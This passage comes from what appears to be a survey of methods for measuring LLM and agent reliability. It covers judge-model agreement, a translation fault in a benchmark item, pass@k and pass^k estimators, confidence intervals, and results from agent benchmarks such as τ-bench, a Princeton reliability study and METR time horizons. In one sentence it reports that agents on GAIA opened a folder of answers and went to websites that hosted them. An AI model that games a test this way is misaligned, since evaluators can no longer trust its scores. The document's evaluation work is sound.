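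Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which here is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093. Kappa was 0.932 for agreement on whether the answer was correct.

A kappa near zero could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the inspector applied it differently from people. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language also label the 142 responses. On the 121 where both people gave a definite label, kappa between them was 0.659, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. Neither person's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094.

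Beesetty then gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions that the people had received. Its kappa with the second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 responses. Unlike these instructions, the original prompt used a definition that also covered details the model had "invented", asked for evidence of every kind of failure, gave no worked example, and told the inspector to judge against the reference answer. The experiment does not separate the effects of these four differences. The people and the reinstructed model also saw the same example, which may have led both to read the category narrowly. Their agreement therefore shows that the instructions produce consistent labels, but not that the original inspector's labels were wrong.

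A judge model's labels can be unreliable even when people label consistently. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) examines how models fail after developers compress them by storing their numbers less precisely. Two people sorted 300 responses with a kappa of 0.906, but two judge models agreed on only 71.3% of 600 responses. The judge models' agreement was 90.3% for responses without a failure and 0% in the 36 cases involving "confidence snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning. One of the paper's main findings, that this kind of failure almost disappears in a small model after compression, rests on labels from one of those judges.

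### A clause lost in translation

The inspector in Beesetty's study reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Much of the excess came from a faulty problem, which asks what percentage of all the puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", so Ibrahim's 702 puppies no longer count as spotted and the answer becomes 99 out of 900, or 11%.

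All twelve models scored 0% on the Bengali and Chinese versions. Many gave 11%, which was the right answer to the question as translated. The inspector, whose reference answer was still 89%, recorded collapse in 27 of the 32 sampled responses, while one group of native speakers recorded it in four and the other in eight. One reviewer noted that a model had treated the puppies as having no spots "because spots were not mentioned". An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed the translation error because the 13 was still there.

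With the affected round of testing excluded, the inspector reported collapse only 1.17 times as often as the native speakers did. However, kappa rose only to 0.180, so the lost clause explains most of the difference in overall rates but little of the disagreement about individual responses.

Yeadon and colleagues measured how strongly a reference answer influences a judge. They showed seven judge models the same faulty solutions with either the true answer or the solution's own wrong answer marked as correct. With the wrong answer, the judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often. When sound solutions came with a wrong reference answer, the judges flagged errors 58 points more often, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the working. A wrong answer key can therefore lead judges to report a nonexistent error at a specific step.

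### What the steps reveal about the model

All these labels describe the text a model wrote, which may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%, yet the written explanations never mentioned the order. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model may keep writing steps long after its answer is fixed, though steps tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. A developer who finds a wrong step still has to test whether correcting it changes the answer.

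### Checks before comparing kinds of error

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares kinds of error across models.

| Check | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count the failures that fit several kinds | How much a single label per failure leaves out | None, if the judge recorded each kind separately |
| Change the order of the tests | Whether the most common kind depends on the order | One more pass over the existing verdicts |
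| Have people label a sample | Whether the judge applies the categories as people do | 179 human judgements, and 142 more for a second opinion |
| Break down any gap between judge and people by language and problem | Whether a few faulty items cause it | One extra table, and time to read the items |

Beesetty's reviewers were volunteers. Sun and colleagues paid annotators $2 per solution, and each solution took about ten minutes. At those rates, 321 judgements would cost about $640 and take 54 hours. Checking expert-level material probably costs far more, since each solution in Hard2Verify took two and a half hours.

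The second opinion is worth getting, because without it Beesetty would have blamed the category instead of the prompt. The sample also has to include difficult cases. When reviews had come in for only six languages, the inspector and the native speakers reported collapse at almost the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), but those happened to be the languages in which the models performed best.

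## Repeating each question and reporting the error rate

Testing each item once gives a failure rate but doesn't show whether the same items would fail again. If model A has a 90% chance of solving each item, while model B always solves the same 90% of items and never solves the rest, both would score about 90% on a single run.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
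| Pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) | 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^4 (four successes in four attempts) | 66% | 90% |

A is the better choice for someone who can easily recognize a right answer. A programmer whose tests reject faulty code can rerun A until the code passes, which takes 1.1 attempts on average. Rerunning B doesn't help, because it fails the same items every time. Even without a test, a majority vote over three answers would raise A's accuracy to at least 97% and leave B's at 90%.

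B is the better choice for someone who repeats the same tasks and can't check every answer, because A may get any task wrong on any attempt. An office that fills in the same forms each week can test B once on each form, have a person fill in the ones it gets wrong, and rely on B for the rest.

Real models differ in the same way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same pass@1.

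| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some attempts | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

Astra resembles B, and Kimi-K3 resembles A. *Bank-World* (2026) tested models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. Grok solved 20 tasks at least once but only one on all eight attempts. Claude Opus solved 17 at least once and six on all eight.

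### Estimating the measures from a limited number of attempts

In practice, nobody knows a model's true chance of success on an item. Researchers make n attempts, count c successes, and estimate the two measures as follows:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The second formula gives the share of these choices that contain only successes. The first subtracts from 1 the share that contain only failures. With eight successes in ten attempts, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeed in 28 of them, so pass^2 is 62%. Both fail in one, so pass@2 is 98%.

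The estimate has to be calculated for each item and then averaged over all items. Raising the overall score of 90% to the fourth power gives 66%, which is right for model A but badly wrong for model B.

A common shortcut estimates pass^k for each item as (c/n)ᵏ, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this estimate is too high on average, because raising the success rate to a power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. Kimi-K3's published pass^20 of 17.6% comes from the shortcut, but it solved only 68 of 507 tasks on every attempt, which gives 13.4%. Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes.

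The unbiased formula is very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts, for a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%. The formula's estimates would average 16.8% over many tests, but a single estimate for one task is unreliable. Making many more attempts than k, or reporting a smaller k, reduces the noise.

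Both formulas also assume that the attempts are interchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this holds only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind, such as a changed database record, that affects later ones.

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. They compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve. Anyone who looked only at pass@1 might have thought the model could now solve many new tasks.

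### How precise is a failure rate?

If a model fails a share f of n independent items, the usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. For 20 failures in 200 items, the interval runs from about 6% to 14%. Halving its width takes four times as many items.

This formula doesn't work when a model makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. A model with a true failure rate f has probability (1 − f)ⁿ of passing all n items. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives an upper 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

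*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates written requirements into a formal engineering language. The system had no failures in 604 cases, so its failure rate is probably below 0.5%. That limit applies to the whole system, which revises each output until it passes a checking program, but only 51% of first drafts passed.

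A claim of 99.9% reliability means a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Kaur calculates that 2,995 independent trials without a failure are enough to support it. If any trials fail, the test needs to be larger.

| Failures observed | Independent items needed to support 99.9% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

A model whose true failure rate is below the claimed limit of 0.1% may still make an error on the test. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of answering all 2,995 items correctly. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A tester who expects a few failures should therefore plan a larger test from the start, because adding items until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

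### Why repeated attempts are not new items

If a model makes no errors in 3,000 attempts, ten at each of 300 items, the upper limit on its failure rate for new items is still about 1%, because the test included only 300 different items. If a model like B always fails the same 1% of all possible items, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them, and repeating those 300 items doesn't change that chance.

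Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the same mistake with simulated data from 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. The average score was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for new tasks of the same kind is 7.3 points.

The variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error, is (V + W/K)/M. Here M is the number of items, K is the number of attempts at each, V measures how much the true success rates differ between items, and W measures how much the results vary between attempts at the same item. More attempts per item reduce only the W/K term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per item, four attempts halve the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than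 two-thirds. Doubling the number of items and trying each once also halves it, with half as many model calls as four attempts per item. Adding items is therefore a more efficient way to estimate an average, though measuring pass^k still requires repeats.

The exception is a user with a fixed list of tasks. An office that only ever fills in the same 20 forms has no new items, so the first term drops out and the office can make the estimate as precise as it wants just by adding repeats.

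Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the benchmark is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. The correction depends on how similar the results are within each group of related questions, so a tester has to calculate it from the data. The software package *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

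Altered copies can be even more closely related. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems and found that a few values caused most of the failures. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the small model gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test of thousands of versions would have missed most of these errors if it never used 2/7.

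This concentration can also reduce the number of attempts needed to measure a failure rate. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value normally takes some 10 million attempts. Kim and colleagues use an initial round of tests to find the values that tend to cause failures, and then sample those values more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, they give these failures less weight, so a failure on a value sampled 50 times as often as normal counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling. On one problem, they used it to distinguish two models that were both more than 99.9% reliable, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. These rates are for majority votes over 16 attempts, so they don't apply to someone who asks once.

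When two models take the same test, comparing them item by item is more precise than comparing their averages, because both tend to score low on the same items. In an example from Miller where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

### Settings to fix and report

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested. A published failure rate should therefore come with the settings that produced it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that developers of open reasoning models used different temperatures, length limits, numbers of attempts and testing software.

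Temperature, or the randomness in choosing tokens, has no consistent effect:

- In *ToolFailBench* (2026), raising it above zero left one model's tool-use score almost unchanged, at 75.6% instead of 75.5%.
- In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 0 to 0.6 improved a heavily compressed model's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The model also got stuck in loops less often.
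- In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the same change lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems from 66.7% to 60.0%. With only 60 problems, that is a difference of four and could be due to chance.

Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to get steadier results. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model that way. Temperature zero turns a 60% success rate on a true/false question into 100%, and a 40% rate into 0%. If a model's success rates on such questions are spread evenly between a third and 100%, its average score rises from 67% to 75% even though the model is no better. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, so a single wrong answer from one of them may be a chance error or one the model makes consistently.

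The other settings can matter more. Some of the evidence comes from studies described in earlier sections.

| Setting | What to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget | Reasoning level and maximum output length | Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's scores for finding wrong steps by 7 to 9 points (Sun and colleagues). |
| Tools | Whether the model could search, calculate or run code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles by writing a program than by listing the moves (Lawsen). |
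| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | A warning about common errors raised o4-mini's pass rate on proofs by 3.5 points, which may be chance (Guo, Liu and colleagues). |
| Model version | Exact name and test date | Qwen3.6-27B scored 32.9% on the business tasks and Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.7% (Li and colleagues). |
| Missing answers | Number of them, and how they count | Leaving them out raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on hard Sudokus by 21 points (*Lattice Deduction Transformers*). |

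These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which setting matters most in general. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) changes one setting at a time and repeats each test 30 times, which is a better way to find out for a particular system. A newer version can also do worse than an older one. GPT-5.4 solved 128 of the 507 business tasks every time, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82 every time.

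Testers need a separate rule for counting refusals. Suppose a model gives 85 right answers and five wrong ones, and declines ten questions. Its failure rate is 15% if refusals count as failures, 5% if they count as successes, and 5.6% if the tester leaves them out. Pan and colleagues would count a refusal as reliable behaviour when the model lacks the support for an answer and passes the case to a person. That suits a clinic with staff to take over, but not an automated service with no staff at night. If testers publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, each user can apply the appropriate rule.

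Technical errors have a large effect on pass^k. Li and colleagues count a failed connection as a failed attempt. If 1% of attempts fail at random for technical reasons, a model that never makes a mistake will have a pass^20 of only 82%. Counting these errors is right for a buyer of the complete service, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how well the model reasons.

### From failure probability to expected incidents

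The expected number of incidents is the number of requests multiplied by the probability of failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 50,000 requests would produce 50 incidents on average.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this calculation to safety failures. Four models answered each of 90 prompts 100 times at temperature zero. The prompts covered 18 kinds of risk, and a judge model classified the responses. The table gives the expected incidents per 100,000 requests for two of the models under three definitions of failure.

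| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| The above, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Any of the above, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B comes out ahead under every definition, but its advantage ranges from 2.5-fold to 11-fold. It produced gibberish in 6% of responses, which Gemma never did, while Gemma much more often failed to refuse clearly. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.8 reduced GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate under the broadest definition from about 8% to 3%, but changed the other three models' rates little. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, so that a garbled reply counts for less than a dangerous one.

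The incident counts are less precise than they look because each model's 9,000 responses came from only 90 prompts. If every prompt either always or never caused a failure, Gemma's 19.5% failure rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which corresponds to roughly 11,000 to 28,000 incidents. The counts also apply only to requests like the test prompts, and few everyday requests are like them.

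Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides such differences. With three attempts per prompt, the two models had safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Applying the same scoring rule, which gives half credit for an unclear refusal, to the responses from the 100-attempt test gives 0.876 and 0.924. But extra attempts make an average more precise without systematically lowering it, so something other than the number of attempts, perhaps a difference in scoring, must explain most of the gap. Repetition does reveal which prompts fail occasionally. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of showing no failures in three attempts, but only a 13% chance in 100.

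Multiplying the number of requests by the failure probability gives the right average number of failures even if failures are related, but the actual number can then vary much more. If failures are independent and average 50 a month, there will usually be between 36 and 64. If they all come from one type of request, there may be none for months and then hundreds in a week. An organization staffing for these incidents should therefore plan for more than the average, and should also allow for uncertainty in the failure rate. For example, a model with no failures on 3,000 independent items could still cause up to 100 incidents per 100,000 requests.

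## Testing agents over many steps and turns

An agent's mistake can change the situation it faces next. Suppose an airline's agent misreads a booking number. If the search finds no booking, the agent can notice the error and ask the customer again. If the number belongs to another passenger, the agent may change the wrong booking and carry on from there.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has compared the way errors accumulate over many steps to compound interest. He said that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps makes the outcome random (Fortune, 2025). Like the same calculation for puzzles, this assumes that nobody corrects an error along the way. Researchers can observe how often corrections happen by testing agents.

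### A simulated customer, a database and a policy

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark τ-bench in 2024. In each test, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent being tested talks to this customer, uses tools to read and change a database, and must follow a written policy.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) gives an example of a multi-turn task. A customer asks to change a reservation, then asks about adding travel insurance, and finally decides to cancel. The agent should request the user ID, explain that it can't add insurance during a change, ask the reason for cancelling, and say that the refund will arrive within five to seven business days.

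The score depends mainly on what the database contains at the end of the conversation. An agent fails if it makes the right change and then accidentally undoes it, even if everything it told the customer was correct. But it can skip an identity check and still pass if it makes the right change. An agent can also fail because the simulated customer gave it the wrong details.

τ-bench introduced pass^k, because a company needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time. In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

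Scores have risen a lot since then. In a second version, τ²-bench, the simulated customer also has tools. For example, a phone company's customer can change a setting when instructed to. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, continuously runs τ²-bench's airline tasks. Claude Fable 5 led on 22 October 2026 with 80.2%. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare providers, since the same model's score can vary by provider.

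The third version, τ³-bench, corrects faulty tasks from the earlier ones. Koren and colleagues had two judge models rate its 50 airline tasks, and the ratings were still low. The judges' average scores for how well the expected behaviour fits the task description were 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10. The ratings were low partly because τ³-bench usually specifies only the final outcome, while the judges also looked for the steps.

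Their other finding matters more to a company with a long rulebook. Only 31% or 46% of the policy's rules, depending on the judge, came up in at least three tasks where the customer wanted something the rule forbids. An agent could therefore score well without showing that it would uphold the other rules under pressure.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, evaluates agents on more than their success rate. It uses four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

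| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, follow a similar path and cost about the same | Results still vary between attempts, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | Most models cope with faults and formats, but rewording still hurts many |
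| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence has become more realistic, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling which tasks they failed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm could be | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers planned five attempts per task, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. In separate runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated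 its confidence from 0 to 100.

Outcome consistency for a task is the square of the difference between the share of attempts that succeed and the share that fail. Five successes in five attempts give 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With only five attempts per task, random variation makes the score somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0 but will average 0.2.

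Discrimination is the part of predictability that measures whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures. The score is the fraction of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 means it always was, and guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on τ-bench, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5* page.

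An agent's confidence can be realistic on average and still do a poor job of distinguishing its successes from its failures. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its average confidence matches its success rate, but a manager can't use those reports to decide which doubtful cases to send to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents choose similar kinds of action from one attempt to the next but vary the order. Order can matter, for instance if an agent sometimes charges a card before checking the stock. However, the gap between the scores for kinds of action and for order is weak evidence of a planning problem, because the two scores use different measures of distance and a change of order can lower only the order score.

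The software around the model also affected the results. The study's public dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists faults that the researchers fixed before the final version. On GAIA, agents could open a folder that contained the answers, and many went straight to websites that hosted them. Agents also failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. These successes and failures are weak evidence of how well the agents reason.

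### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately because a rare disaster might barely lower the average.

The table shows the dashboard's scores for three of the 15 models, averaged over the two benchmarks.

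| | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Between the first and last columns, accuracy rises by 63 points out of 100 and reliability by only 16. But Claude 3 Haiku's reliability score was already 0.69, which left less room to improve than accuracy had. Relative to that room, reliability still lags, but by much less. The most accurate model closed about three-quarters of the gap to perfect accuracy and about half of the gap to perfect reliability. Most of the reliability gain came from predictability, while robustness was close to its maximum from the start.

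News reports describe a larger gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, writes that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the one-seventh figure for customer service, which τ-bench tests, but it matches the yearly gains that causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* reports for GAIA, 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. The researchers themselves also describe hardly any improvement in reliability on GAIA and a moderate one on τ-bench, so Kahn probably swapped the two benchmarks.

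These ratios also come from the February 2026 preprint, whose consistency formula mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the error, and their general conclusion did not change. On GAIA, they found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

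In late November 2026, those two and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the newest models on the dashboard. The dashboard had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the lag persists in the models people would buy today.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, though for unsupervised work with high stakes they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%. Reliability may also be improving quickly in absolute terms, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend were linear, reliability scores would reach 100% in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

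### Why a model that fails can look consistent

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 have the same consistency score, although Claude 3 Haiku solves about a sixth of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solves nearly three-quarters. This happens because the formula gives five failures on a task the same score as five successes.

On the τ-bench tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. These figures fit three attempts per task instead of five, with 16 successes in 78 attempts and the same result every time on 19 of the 26 tasks. If so, the model failed at least 16 tasks on every attempt. On GAIA, its accuracy was 12.9% and its outcome consistency was 0.84. That consistency was as high as that of models with accuracies of 69% to 79%, according to the leaderboard's *Benchmark* page.

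An agent's consistency score can fall when the agent improves. If an agent goes from zero to three successes in five attempts at a task, its accuracy on that task rises by 60 percentage points, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. This may be one reason larger models often seem less consistent than smaller ones, in addition to the researchers' explanation that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

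The other parts of the overall score are similarly independent of accuracy. An agent that solves 10% of tasks with both the original and the reworded instructions gets full marks for robustness to rewording. If it also reports low confidence whenever it fails, its predictability score will be high. An agent could therefore have an excellent reliability score while failing 90% of its tasks.

This is partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted to separate how often an agent fails from how it fails. But the overall score should never be used alone. A buyer who wants to know how often an agent will get a repeated task right needs pass^k, which gives no credit for failing every time.

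The equal weights are also debatable. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, points out that a bank would worry far more about rule violations than about uneven costs, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priorities.

Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict failures in real use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given warning of well-known incidents, such as the New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. But they did not run the measures on that chatbot, and it is much easier to explain an incident afterwards than to predict it.

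### What changed without the faulty tasks

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them in 2025, which is why the Princeton study uses only 26. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it must not cancel, and some tasks asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

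The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages allow a comparison for that model at its highest reasoning setting. They use the preprint's consistency formula, which gives the share of tasks that had the same result on every attempt.

| GPT-5.2 | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Predictability | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.44 | 0.54 |
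| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The model's failure rate fell from 48% to 32%. The best accuracy among the 13 models on the dashboard at the time rose from 58.8% to 83.1%, so the original benchmark greatly overstated how often the best agents fail at sound tasks.

Predictability improved for almost every model because the benchmark had been recording overconfidence whenever an agent solved a task, said it was confident, and was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. GPT-5.2's consistency also rose, but other models' consistency did not reliably improve.

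The figures imply that GPT-5.2 still passed about a third of its attempts at the 24 faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may have had only minor faults, or the agent may sometimes have made the same mistake as the answer key. Removing the faulty tasks leaves only 26, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of up to 15 points either way, and small differences between leading agents are weak evidence that one is better.

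### Instructions spread over several turns

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how this affects language models, using 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. They took complete sets of instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each set into pieces. A simulated user then revealed one piece per turn.

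When the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance was 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. To check whether splitting had garbled the instructions, the researchers also listed all the pieces in a single message. The models then did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came mostly from spreading the information over several turns.

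Across repeated runs, the models' good runs (the 90th percentile of each model's scores) got only about 15% worse, but the gap between good runs and bad runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but much less dependably.

The conversations suggest that this happened because models tended to propose a full answer before they had all the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept building on that answer when later messages contradicted it. Users can remedy this by starting a new conversation and putting all the information in the first message.

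Those models are now old, and the 39% is not an estimate for current ones. Newer agents score high on τ-bench, where customers also reveal their requests gradually, so they can cope with this in at least one setting. But τ-bench has no version in which the customer says everything at once, so it can't measure how much the gradual conversation lowers scores. A company can measure this for its own tasks by running each one both ways.

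### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Both are measured in the person's working time, not the agent's.

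In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the figures were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Newer models handle much longer tasks, but this pair still shows why one horizon is not enough to compare models, since Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon but the shorter 80% horizon.

METR's curve is logistic, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Claude Opus 4.5's odds are 4:1 on 27-minute tasks and even on 289-minute tasks. Those lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each doubling cuts the odds by about 45%. These factors give the following chances of success.

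| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

By these estimates, which model is better depends on the length of the job. The differences are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

If compounding errors alone explained failures, so that an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so it failed short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict. Some short tasks are probably hard for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unfamiliar tool.

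Even at its 80% horizon, an agent fails one task in five. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which suggests that the curve can't be extrapolated that far. At high success rates, a few faulty or unusually hard short tasks would determine the result. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure it directly, on many tasks of the length and kind it plans to give the agent.

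## How well one benchmark predicts another

The easiest way to check a benchmark's criterion validity is to compare it with another benchmark, because this requires only scores, while a comparison with real use requires records of how the models performed in a setting such as a clinic or an office. If scores on one reasoning test don't predict scores on a similar test, they are unlikely to predict how a model handles real work. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because both tests may differ from real work in the same way.

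Many benchmark developers skip even this step. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, nearly a fifth of which tested reasoning. The table gives the share of papers that reported each kind of evidence.

| Evidence in the paper | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
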